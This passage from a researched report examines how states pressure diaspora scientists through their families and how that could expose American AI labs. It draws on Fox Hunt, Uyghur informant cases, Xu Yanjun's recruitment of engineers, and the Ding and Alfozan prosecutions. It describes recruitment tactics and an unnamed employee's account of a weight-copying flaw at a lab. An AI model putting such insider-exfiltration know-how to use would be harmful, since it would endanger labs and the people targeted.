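This change of scope also undermines the most quoted comparison. Head Topics' *China Expands Illegal Overseas Police Stations to 1250 Centers Globally* reports a "12-fold increase" over 2022, and a rise in Canada from five to 18, but much of that increase could come from counting more kinds of contact. Safeguard Defenders' own series for liaison points is better evidence of growth. It rises from 73 at the end of 2015 to 1,178 at the end of 2025. This series still depends on what agencies publish, and Harth says Chinese police have become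 more careful since 2022 about naming the associations they work with, so recent years may be undercounted.

Harth and her colleagues call 1,247 a conservative figure because they treat every overseas association affiliated with the All-China Federation of Returned Overseas Chinese as a potential liaison point. The federation, the Party-led body that supplies the network, counts tens of thousands of these associations. That is a reason to watch the federation, but affiliation alone is poor evidence that an association monitors anyone.

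The network is also much thinner abroad than in China. Head Topics puts the Chinese diaspora at more than 60 million people, which is about 48,000 for each liaison point. China has about one grid worker for every 1,000 people. A liaison point could not keep a file on everyone in its area, but it could help an official find a particular person.

The Tribune's *China expands global surveillance network with 1,247 overseas liaison points* cites an Epoch Times summary saying that a liaison body in Brussels was assigned to compile information on prominent overseas Chinese. It also puts more than 40 of the points in the United States, at least ten of them in New York. The Jinan University documents recommended approaching chip specialists through hometown and professional associations, so bodies of this kind could be used both to compile information and to approach specialists. Nobody has published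 a case in which a liaison point passed on a scientist's name and officers then went to the scientist's family.

### China's denials and other objections

Introvigne describes three Chinese answers to the 2022 reports. Beijing first called the reports a hoax, then said the stations were volunteer service platforms run by local associations, and finally announced that the stations had closed. The first answer is hard to reconcile with the Chinese police publications from which Safeguard Defenders took its list. The second is partly right, because local associations hosted many stations and offered services, but it leaves open what else went on there.

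In 2023 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson rejected the term "police stations", and China says it respects international law and does not interfere in other countries' affairs. According to Antena 3's *Poliția chineză operează în Europa*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article, neither the ministry nor China's mission to the European Union responded to requests for comment on the new report. Safeguard Defenders presented its findings in The Hague at a summit of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a group of lawmakers that the ministry has previously described as "anti-China".

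China's own agencies publish the returns as law enforcement successes, so China does not dispute them in the same way. The disagreement is about legality. Safeguard Defenders says that officials who bypass a host country's courts break international law whether or not the fugitive is guilty, while China presents the same operations as bringing corrupt people to justice.

Some doubts about the station counts come from people with no stake in defending Beijing. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, found that Safeguard Defenders' first 2022 report contained an error about a police operation aimed at northern Myanmar, and the group corrected it. Canada's public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, said that nobody had yet investigated the specific allegations about 18 points in Canada and that they required care. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police closed an investigation into two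 Montreal service centres without laying charges, and the organisations that run them are suing the federal government.

Elsewhere, courts have supported the allegations. Of the two men charged over the station that the FBI raided in New York in 2022, one pleaded guilty in 2024 and a jury convicted the other in May 2026. In 2025, French authorities expelled the de facto head of a business association linked to a similar station. The Tribune reports that France's highest administrative court ruled in June 2026 that the station had acted as a conduit for the Party and the Ministry of Public Security.

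These outcomes suggest that being on the list justifies investigating an association but not assuming it is guilty. This matters to Chinese researchers abroad, who may belong to a hometown association because it helped them find a flat.

### The FBI: tactics and cases

The FBI has had a public page on transnational repression since February 2022. On its podcast, the FBI listed the main tactics, which range from stalking, online disinformation and hacking to attempted murder. They also include threatening or detaining relatives in the country of origin and withholding documents such as passports. These last two matter most to researchers abroad, but Freedom House does not tally them case by case.

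Emily Morales, who leads the FBI's analysis programme, said that people are sometimes pressured to monitor their own communities because they have relatives in the origin state. Roman Rozhavsky, the head of its counterintelligence division, said that one critical remark can be enough to make a student a target, because governments such as China's encourage others to report it. Both described the targets as critics, members of diasporas and minorities. Neither mentioned scientists whose work a government wants, or said how many people had asked the FBI for help.

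The FBI sends each tip to a field office and to its Transnational Repression Cell, and checks whether anyone has broken federal law. This suits criminal investigation but makes the results a poor measure of pressure through families. Even a complete record of federal crimes would leave out police visits to parents in China, and people have little reason to report these visits if they know that American police cannot act.

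The closest thing to an official American figure is a 2022 statement by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, that hundreds of people in the United States were on the official Fox Hunt list. He said China was also pursuing "a whole lot more" who were not on the list. He was referring to people China wanted returned, and he did not break the number down by profession.

Prosecutions provide better evidence, but about fewer people. Prosecutors have used general charges such as stalking, bribery, conspiracy to kidnap or murder, and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. In the New Jersey Fox Hunt case, a jury examined evidence of how the organisers had used a man's father against him, which is stronger evidence than any database entry. But counting such cases would measure only how often foreign agents get caught in the United States, and would miss officers who never leave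 their own country.

Other American agencies do not fill the gap. In October 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that no president had ever invoked a 1981 law barring arms sales to countries that persistently intimidate people in the United States. Because the law requires little reporting, it was also unclear how far officials had considered using it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress check whether agencies are carrying out the office's recommendations on repression inside the country.

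The intelligence agencies discussed transnational repression in their annual threat assessment for 2024 and named intimidation of relatives among the methods. Their assessments for 2025 and 2026 do not discuss it. Leaving it out was a choice about what to include and doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, since Freedom House recorded 126 new incidents in 2025.

The law requires the State Department to cover the subject in its annual human rights reports. The most recent reports, which cover 2024, describe allegations involving 51 governments, some of which appear only because they helped another state reach its critics.

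### Why there is no rate for scientists

None of the three bodies publishes the number of scientists who came under pressure in a given period. Calculating a rate for scientists would require that number and the number who could have come under pressure. Freedom House breaks its totals down by government, tactic and region, but not by profession. The accounts that Safeguard Defenders took from Chinese sources mostly concern people accused of corruption or other economic crimes. The FBI officials gave no number.

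Dividing the 12,292 returns by a diaspora of 60 million gives a rate of about one person in 4,900 over ten years. But this average includes people whom Fox Hunt had no reason to pursue, and those it did pursue were mainly alleged fugitives. The rate for AI researchers could be much lower, because few of them are wanted for a crime, or much higher if it included requests for information, which the 12,292 leaves out.

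Individual cases show that scientists are among those affected. Harth and Chen dedicated their study of Fox Hunt to Mihriay Erkin, the Uyghur researcher who went home from Japan and died in detention. One case can't show how often this happens, and because of her uncle's activism, hers may not be typical of researchers without political connections.

The closest existing measurement is the 2018 survey in which 9 per cent of responding China scholars said the authorities had interviewed them. Unlike the larger totals, that survey started from a known group, but it left out engineers and natural scientists. A similar survey of foreign-national staff at laboratories and technology companies could ask whether officials had approached them or their families, and what the officials wanted. It would still miss people too frightened to answer, and police visits that parents had not told their children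 about.

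## When the demand is for information

When governments have used these forms of pressure to get information, they have mostly wanted information about people, such as who attends a meeting or where an activist lives. Demands for a scientist's professional knowledge are rarer in the public record. The clearest example is a doctor who says he refused such a demand from Iran.

### Ahmadreza Djalali and the letters from Evin prison

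Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian-born specialist in disaster medicine, lived in Sweden and did research there, in Italy and in Belgium. In a letter from prison, published in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Swedish Resident Facing Death Penalty* (2017), he says that two people from a military centre and the intelligence ministry met him during a visit to Iran in 2014. They asked him to gather information on European Union states, including their critical infrastructure, defences against chemical, biological and nuclear attack, operational plans, and research projects on terrorism and crises. He writes that he told them he was a scientist, not a spy, and would rather stop working with Iranian universities than do it. They asked him to forget the meeting and assured him that he would have no trouble.

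He believed them and kept travelling. In autumn 2015 an organisation tied to the Iranian military invited him to lecture on how health systems withstand attacks. About six months later, intelligence officers arrested him during another academic visit and accused him of passing secrets to Israel. Djalali says his interrogators tortured him and threatened to harm his children in Sweden and his mother in Iran until he confessed. In October 2017 a Revolutionary Court sentenced him to death for "corruption on earth", relying mainly on those confessions.

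Djalali is the only source for the 2014 meeting, and he wrote his account while facing execution. In November 2017 the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found that his trial had been so unfair that his detention was arbitrary. That finding discredits the conviction but does not confirm the meeting. His letter is at least more precise than later versions of the story. It names European states, whereas AgenSIR's *Iran*, an Italian news report, quotes an Amnesty International spokesman as saying that Iran had asked Djalali to spy on Israel.

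A rival explanation, given in Amnesty International's *Iran*, an appeal on Djalali's behalf, is that Iranian authorities held him hostage to exchange him for former officials on trial abroad. The McCain Institute's *Ten Years Held Hostage* (2026) names two, Hamid Nouri in Sweden and Asadollah Asadi in Belgium. But European police arrested Asadi in 2018 and Nouri in 2019, so neither man can be the reason Iran arrested Djalali in 2016. The hope of an exchange better explains why Iran has kept him. Iran may also have wanted a European resident to bargain with later, but that motive would not rule out the earlier request to spy.

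Djalali is still in prison under sentence of death, according to the latest reports. Sweden released Nouri in June 2024 in return for two Swedes, but not Djalali. The Brussels Times reports in *VUB professor held in Iran is still alive, says family* that he had a heart attack in May 2025 and then disappeared within the prison system for more than three months before the authorities returned him to Evin prison in Tehran. War broke out in February 2026, and Kumar (2026) writes in *Iran's Political Prisoners Are in the Firing Line* that Djalali rang his wife from Evin on 3 March while bombs fell on the city. Later that month Iran announced that it had hanged another Swedish-Iranian, Kourosh Keyvani, for spying for Israel. Amnesty International's Austrian section last updated its petition on 18 August 2026 and still described Djalali as in immediate danger of execution.

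Two other prisoners have described similar offers. Aras Amiri, an Iranian who worked for the British Council in London, wrote to the head of Iran's judiciary in June 2019 that at a third meeting she had turned down an "explicit invitation for cooperation". The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Jailed British Council Employee Says She Rejected “Explicit Invitation” to Spy* (2019) adds that several detained Iranians with homes abroad allege the same pressure. Kylie Moore-Gilbert, an Australian-British academic whom the Revolutionary Guards arrested after a conference in 2018, wrote from prison rejecting an offer to work for their intelligence branch. Fox News reports that the offer was freedom in exchange for spying. She was not an Iranian national and had no parents in Tehran for the officers to threaten, so their leverage was her own imprisonment.

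The three accounts support one another on the kind of request officials made, though each comes from a prisoner with a motive for telling it. All three refused. Someone who agreed would have flown back to Europe and had no reason to write a letter about it, so the Iranian cases show that officials ask academics to spy but not how many agree.

### Uyghurs told to report on other Uyghurs

The largest body of evidence on forced informing concerns Uyghurs, and the best of it includes recordings. The BBC's *China using families as 'hostages' to quash Uyghur dissent abroad* describes a refugee in Britain, whom it calls Alim. He had not spoken to his mother for six years when a Chinese police officer rang each of them on a separate phone and held the two screens face to face. They cried for most of the call. When the officer rang again, he asked Alim to go to meetings of Uyghur activists in London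 and pass on what he learned. Before protests, the callers asked who would attend.

They also offered him money to take campaign leaders to restaurants. They suggested that he set up a company to explain the money if anyone asked, and told him that other people already had such companies. Alim, who eventually refused, gave the BBC recordings of calls in which the officer asked him to spy. The officer implied the threat to Alim's mother by showing that he controlled the phone.

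Other accounts follow the same pattern with harsher terms. Police in Xinjiang offered to let a man in Turkey, whom VOA calls Ablet, see his imprisoned son through a camera. They then asked him to photograph Uyghurs in Turkey, and promised him pay and his son's release. He refused too. In UHRP's *Spy For Us — Or Never Speak To Your Family Again*, a man identified as O. began receiving messages from a state security officer three days after his son disappeared into a re-education camp. The officer, himself a Uyghur, gave his real name and asked for the names, phone numbers and activities of Uyghurs in Turkey. It is unclear whether officials detained the son to make the demand or took advantage of his detention afterwards. Amnesty International's *Nowhere feels safe* describes Uyghurs who were told they would not see their families again unless they informed on their neighbours.

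David Tobin of the University of Sheffield and Nyrola Elimä, an independent researcher, surveyed or interviewed 48 of the roughly 400 Uyghurs in Britain. Two-thirds said Chinese police had contacted them directly and pressed them to spy, give up advocacy or stop talking to the media. In Turkey, 80 per cent of 148 respondents reported similar threats. Both figures combine demands for information with demands for silence, so the share in Britain whom police asked to spy could be anywhere below two-thirds. People who had been threatened may also have been more willing to take part, which would inflate the figures.

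Tobin and Elimä (2023), in *We know you better than you know yourself*, found that since 2017 Chinese authorities had used Uyghur informants more and backed off from harassing people who resisted. If so, officers may be asking many people and concentrating on those who give in.

One of the London activists to whom Alim confided told the BBC that such requests were very common and that almost everyone rejected them, though an activist leader would hear mostly from people who had refused. The belief that some people accept also does harm. Abdurehim Paraç, who has lived in Istanbul since 2014, said young people were staying away from meetings because they feared spies. Uyghurs there have shared a video in which a young man, apparently captured and beaten by other Uyghurs, confesses to spying for Beijing. A confession obtained that way isn't evidence that he was a spy, but it shows how frightened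 the community has become.

The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "totally groundless" and said China protects Uyghurs' communication with relatives abroad, but this seems inconsistent with the recordings.

Officials in these cases wanted different information from what they would seek from a laboratory. Any member of a small community can say who came to a meeting, but only a few people have access to a chip design or a reactor model, and an officer would have to find one of them first. But police may not always choose families for their politics. Julie Millsap, an American who campaigns for Uyghur rights and whose husband is Han Chinese, confronted an officer over a video call when he visited her sister-in-law. He told her that police were arranging visits to all local families with relatives in the United States. He may have said so to excuse himself. If it was true, the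 visits would have included any local parents of engineers working in the United States.

### Russian approaches to people who travel home

The security services of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have for years used their public yearbooks to warn people, including students and academics, that Russian intelligence officers approach travellers at the border or on family visits. The officers can question a traveller alone, search his phone, and threaten to block his next crossing or charge him with smuggling if he does not cooperate. The Lithuanian assessments describe Belarus's KGB treating Belarusians who live in Lithuania in much the same way.

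In 2018 an Estonian court sentenced Aleksei Vasilev, a young Russian studying information technology in north-eastern Estonia, to four years in prison for helping the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, prepare computer crimes against Estonian state institutions. In June 2024 another Estonian court sentenced Viacheslav Morozov, a Russian political scientist who had taught at the University of Tartu for more than a decade, to six years and three months for working for Russian military intelligence.

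Both convictions are strong evidence that Russian services recruit inside universities, but weak evidence of coercion, because the prosecution had to prove what the men did for Russia and not why they agreed. The yearbooks describe pressure on travellers as routine. The services that write them see files that nobody else does, but they publish few cases and no count, and they write partly to discourage travel to Russia, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Morozov could offer knowledge of Estonian politics and the people who made it, so his case, like the Uyghur ones, is of little help in understanding demands for technology.

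### The trial of Xu Yanjun

From 2013, Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, pursued experts at aviation companies in the United States and Europe to obtain technology. The case against him is the fullest public record of how a Chinese intelligence officer worked to get engineers to talk. In October 2018 he became the first such officer extradited to the United States for trial.

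The Justice Department's account of Xu's method begins in March 2017, when an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati was invited to give a talk at a Chinese university. The engineer worked on engine parts made of composite materials, which GE's competitors had been unable to copy. He travelled to China and gave the talk, and his hosts paid his expenses and a fee. They also introduced him to Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for a provincial science association.

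GE and the FBI found out about the visit, and from then on the engineer worked with them. In January 2018 Xu asked for information on system specifications and the design process. With GE's approval, the engineer sent him two pages with a warning that the contents were proprietary. In February Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and suggested that they meet in Europe. Xu flew to Belgium for the meeting on 1 April, and police arrested him. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. In November 2024 the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange.

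The Justice Department's account of the GE approach describes no threat to the engineer's family. Xu relied on flattery, a modest fee and the habits of academic life, and he made each request only slightly worse than the one before. Family ties still helped him, because an engineer born in China has reasons to go there anyway, and an invitation to lecture during a private trip let Xu meet him there. If the engineer had hesitated later, Xu could have used what he knew about the undeclared talk, the payment and the relatives. It is unknown whether he would have done so, because the FBI intervened before he needed to.

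Xu's other known recruit in the United States was Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago who later enlisted in the US Army. Officers approached him during his visits to China and gave him cash, and he swore loyalty to their cause. His tasks included supplying background reports on eight naturalised Americans born in China or Taiwan, most of whom had worked for defence contractors. A jury convicted him in 2022. Ji was a willing recruit, but an officer would want reports like these before deciding whether to approach someone with an invitation or through a parent.

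In another case, Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, sold information about his ship to a Chinese officer, and a jury convicted him in August 2025. He had told his mother about the arrangement, and prosecutors said she urged him to continue because it might help him get a government job in China. An employer who looked only for frightened relatives would miss a case like that.

### Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law

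The argument that Chinese citizens cannot refuse a demand for information usually rests on the National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help, and Article 10 lets them work inside and outside China. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs them can face a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

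Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security, argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that these articles changed the nature of the duty, because earlier Chinese laws had required citizens to help catch foreign spies and this one also required them to help gather intelligence. On that reading, a Chinese engineer in California has a legal duty to hand over what an officer asks for.

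Lawyers have disputed how far the duty extends. In a 2018 declaration for the telecoms company Huawei, the Chinese firm Zhong Lun concluded that the law did not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and staff abroad. It stressed the phrase "in accordance with the law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. In 2019 the Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling thought the law could apply to Chinese citizens wherever they live, because the text contains no geographical limit.

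The Swedish reading seems closer to the law's wording, because nothing in Article 7 exempts citizens who have left. But the law has less practical force abroad than the popular version suggests. Chinese police can't detain someone in California for 15 days, though they can detain her when she visits China and they can talk to her parents. They could do both before 2017. Police threatened the Uyghur factory worker in the Netherlands through his brother in 2014, three years before Article 7 existed.

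Jeremy Daum makes this point in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024). He argues that commentators have made too much of the law's wording, which resembles general duties of cooperation elsewhere in Chinese law, and that the real worry is that the authorities can pressure people whatever the statute says. The legal scholar Donald Clarke had raised a similar objection to the Huawei declaration, that arguing about the limits of a Chinese statute is of little use if no court will enforce those limits against the security services.

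Article 7 is poor evidence of who is likely to comply. It covers Chinese citizens, including a student with no family left in China, but not a naturalised American whose parents live in Nanjing, because China no longer regards the American as its citizen. The American is far easier to put pressure on. Article 7 is some evidence of what the Chinese state expects of its citizens, and an officer can quote it to make a request sound like an obligation.

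### What studies of convicted spies found

The best long series on why people spy comes from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. Katherine Herbig, who wrote or co-wrote its main studies, collected public information on Americans who spied against their country since 1947. The 2017 edition, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, covers 209 people up to 2015.

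Coercion accounts for only a few per cent of cases. Money was the most common motive over the whole period, and divided loyalty, resentment of an employer and the wish to please someone explain most of the rest. In the 2008 edition, which covered 173 people, about two-thirds of those who had begun spying since 1990 had volunteered, so nobody had to threaten their families.

Foreign ties were much more common than coercion. Of the people who began spying after 1990, more than half had relatives or close friends abroad and roughly a third were naturalised citizens, both larger shares than in the 1980s. Herbig linked the change to the growth of divided loyalties as a motive. When a foreign tie played a part, it was usually through affection for the country or someone in it. Almost none of the millions of Americans with relatives abroad spy, and these figures cannot be used to estimate the chance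 that one of them will, because they cover only people who spied.

The studies fit foreign-national researchers badly in other ways. They cover only American citizens, which leaves out a Chinese or Iranian national at an American laboratory. Most of the people studied had access to classified information, and many had passed official vetting that asks about relatives abroad. Someone whose brother was held by foreign police might never have been hired, so this vetting would lower the share of coerced spies among those who were. Most university laboratories and technology companies have no vetting as thorough.

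### Undercounted or rare

A person who spies to protect her mother has strong reasons to stay silent. Her colleagues may notice no unexplained spending and no grudge. Going to the police puts her mother at risk. Alim had recordings, but he told fellow activists rather than the British police. If she is caught, she may still keep quiet, because saying in open court that state security threatened her mother could prompt officers to visit her mother again. Prosecutors do not need to prove a motive, and if she pleads guilty, no one examines it.

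Court cases give some reason to think that coercion for information is rare. Defendants who had acted under threat would have reason to tell the judge, since it could shorten their sentences, but few defendants have claimed this. Coerced people also make poor agents. They resent the officer, can give him their least useful material, and may report him at any time, as the scholar whom officers held in a Chinese hotel did after leaving. Officers can find volunteers, and engineers who will come to China for a lecture fee, so they have little reason to start with threats.

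Undercounting alone would probably not turn a rare motive into a common one. Suppose 3 per cent of known spies were coerced, and coerced spies are a quarter as likely as others to appear in the records under their true motive. The true share would then be about 11 per cent. For it to reach half, coerced spies would have to be more than 30 times less likely to appear. A gap that large is hard to believe for American citizens with security clearances. For foreign nationals whose families live under a police state, there is no starting figure to correct, and the true share could well be higher.

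The way researchers sort motives also makes coercion harder to find. The officer who pressed Alim used his mother as leverage and offered him cash. If Alim had agreed, and British police had later found the payments and the front company, he would have looked like a man who spied for money.

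## How this coercion would apply to AI labs

Many researchers at American AI companies have close relatives in countries whose officials pressure families. Nobody has published a count of these researchers, so estimates of the labs' exposure have to start from figures on where AI researchers studied.

### Who has relatives within reach

The most quoted figures on where AI researchers come from are from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. Antena 3 reports that in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China, up from 27 per cent in 2019, and 37 per cent were American, up from 31 per cent. MacroPolo sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a rough guide to where they came from.

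Classifying researchers by first degree can understate or overstate how many have relatives in China. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Ohio counts as American. Another who went to college in Shanghai and has since moved her parents to California counts as Chinese, though police in Shanghai can't visit her parents there. The sample covers universities as well as companies, but Antena 3 applies the figure to the staff of AI labs, which MacroPolo did not measure.

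The only evidence of how many of the labs' own employees come from abroad is one person's impression. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes an anonymous senior researcher at a leading American lab, who gave no count but put the foreign-born share of its researchers at "well over 50%" and said that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals.

MacroPolo's two shares leave a quarter of top researchers for all other countries combined. That quarter includes Indians, Canadians and Europeans, so there are far fewer Iranian, Russian, Turkish and Saudi researchers than Chinese ones.

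Most of the Chinese researchers stay in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, followed up on the 2019 sample of 675 people. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution at the time. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

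This finding means that a state that wants what these people know cannot count on their coming home, so it has a reason to approach them abroad. It also means that if officials did press many of them to return, they seldom succeeded. Sheehan and Zhuang did not ask whether anyone had come under pressure, and they describe the reasons for returning as varied and often personal. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that more of China's best young AI researchers now stay in China, so the exposed group in America may stop growing.

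### What an officer could ask for

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone with a copy can run the model. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected. He said OpenAI's own documents recorded the flaw but it went unfixed for months, and he did not know whether it had been fixed since. He is one unnamed source, and the flaw dates from before April 2025. If he was right, even a junior employee under pressure could have copied the weights.

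Training methods are easier to pass on. Current and former lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that foreign spies would mainly want algorithmic knowledge that may amount to a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. To show how much simple ideas can help, Harris and Harris cite three techniques in DeepSeek's V3 model that together made training more than ten times as efficient. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company and it published the techniques, so the example also suggests that Chinese labs can find such insights themselves.

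An ordinary employee under coercion can most easily provide information about her company's plans and staff, because she can do so without opening a restricted file. She may know which approach the company has abandoned, when it expects to release a model, who works on what, and which colleagues are unhappy or have family in the country coercing her. Ji Chaoqun's Chinese handlers sought similar information about people when they asked him for background reports on naturalised Americans.

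Labs also hold information about their users that would interest officials who pursue dissidents, including much that people tell AI models but would never post on Twitter. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

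A demand for information is harder for other people to notice than a demand for silence. When Zhihao Kong withdrew from the Tiananmen commemoration, the organisers knew they had lost a speaker, but an engineer at a lab can answer a question by phone without her colleagues noticing. The first question can seem harmless to her, since the company may publish the answer in six months anyway. Once she has answered, she has something to hide from her employer, and the officer can put pressure on her through that secret as well as through her parents.

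An officer can easily check whether an engineer has stayed silent. If he demands information instead, a frightened engineer can give him something outdated or slightly wrong, and he would need someone with her expertise to find out.

### What people have claimed about the labs

Harris and Harris make the most detailed claim that Chinese officials pressure AI researchers through their families. They run Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security. In April 2025 they set out how the US government might build and protect a superintelligence project, after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals and lab researchers.

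They say that China's Ministry of State Security systematically pressures ethnic Chinese people abroad, including some US citizens, through family and financial ties. They describe an "escalation playbook", which they attribute to intelligence professionals who have worked against it. It starts with small penalties on relatives, such as limits on their healthcare or careers, and moves on to seizing assets, imprisoning relatives and intimidating people on American soil.

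Each of these steps has a documented counterpart in the treatment of activists' and fugitives' families, but Harris and Harris do not connect any of them to a particular lab employee. Their most vivid story is about Chinese students in a Berkeley dormitory, who are said to have panicked during a power cut because they had missed a compulsory check-in and feared that a mother's insulin might not arrive or a brother might lose permission to travel. A resident assistant told this to counterintelligence staff, and a former security executive repeated it to Harris and Harris, with no date or name attached. Amnesty International's student interviews found officials visiting and telephoning parents, which is much less control than making a whole dormitory check in at set times.

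A former intelligence official also told Harris and Harris of non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached university students in China. That would be evidence of a leak, but the official did not say how the research got out. The claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading lab rests on the judgement of people such as a former defence official with counterintelligence experience. Harris and Harris advise the United States to assume that China already has all the labs' algorithmic secrets. That is a sensible assumption for someone designing a secure project, but it is not a finding. They list companies that have probably received the secrets, but say they have no specific information about this. They redacted parts of their report, so they may have better evidence than they published.

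Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified on 30 April to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In his testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), he said the Chinese Communist Party had "tempted or coerced AI researchers to China", using the Thousand Talents recruitment programme to tempt them and Operation Fox Hunt to coerce them.

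The first half of that claim is easy to support, because China recruits scientists openly. For the second half, Lohn cites only Christopher Wray's remarks at a press conference on Fox Hunt, and he names no AI researcher among its targets. His sentence is also about getting researchers to move to China, not getting secrets from those who stay abroad. His advice on talent is to welcome foreign researchers and make it harder for China to draw them back.

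Jacob Coxon made the claim with the largest audience. He said on the PBD Podcast that China already had spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and when the host asked how sure he was, he said 90 per cent. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, publicly warning that both companies were racing towards self-improving AI without enough care.

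Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rest of the conversation. Coxon said people inside the labs talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, though he takes the possibility seriously. He accused nobody, and when the host mentioned a senior OpenAI executive of Asian descent, he said he did not think the man was a spy. He said he wanted labs to vet their staff more thoroughly, but he did not want a witch hunt and admitted he was no expert on security procedures.

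Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible. 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese report, also notes that Coxon offered no evidence. Triolo's criticism seems right about the effect of such a claim on Chinese colleagues, who cannot disprove it, but it doesn't make the claim false. The two companies together employ thousands of people, so a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them is a spy may be reasonable, even if more than 99.9 per cent of the staff are loyal. Coxon did not say how China would have recruited anyone, so even if he is right, his claim is not evidence that China used their families.

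These claims are less independent than they look. Harris and Harris report a running joke at one lab that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, repeats the joke as a sign of what insiders suspect. Coxon mentions jokes too. Amodei has a better view than most because he has access to Anthropic's security reports, but he too was stating an assumption when he said in 2025 that foreign intelligence services had already had some success.

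Mahmood's argument about families rests on reading the 38 per cent figure as a share of likely Chinese nationals, and on the claim that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law leaves them little choice. This shows how many people might be open to pressure, but not that anyone has yielded.

### What the prosecuted cases show

Prosecutors have to prove what they say, so their cases are a better guide to motive. The most important case is against Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. The files described the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains its large models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the later indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files.

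Ding wanted to start a business. Around the time the copying began, an early-stage Chinese company offered him the post of chief technology officer. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he travelled to China to visit the company, joined its investor meetings, and founded his own company in 2023. He circulated a document saying that his firm only needed to copy and upgrade Google's platform. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme. While he was in China promoting the venture, an intern used his badge to make it seem that he was at his desk.

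In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial suggested that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that the evidence showed at most an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing.

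According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the government proved that Ding committed theft but not that a state was involved. Accounts written before the ruling can mislead. Mahmood, for example, wrote in April that Ding had collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, which the trial evidence did not establish. Nobody at the trial is reported to have said that officials threatened Ding's relatives, and his lawyers would have had a strong reason to raise such threats because they were asking for a sentence of three months of home confinement.

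The second case is still open. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, with one count of intercepting oral communications (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty and was released on bond in late November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

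Prosecutors describe something closer to persuasion than coercion in Alfozan's case, although he comes from Saudi Arabia, which has banned exiles' relatives from travelling. They say that a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they do not name, tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he signalled agreement when the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than America did. They suggest that he may have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They have not charged him with spying, but they say more serious charges may follow.

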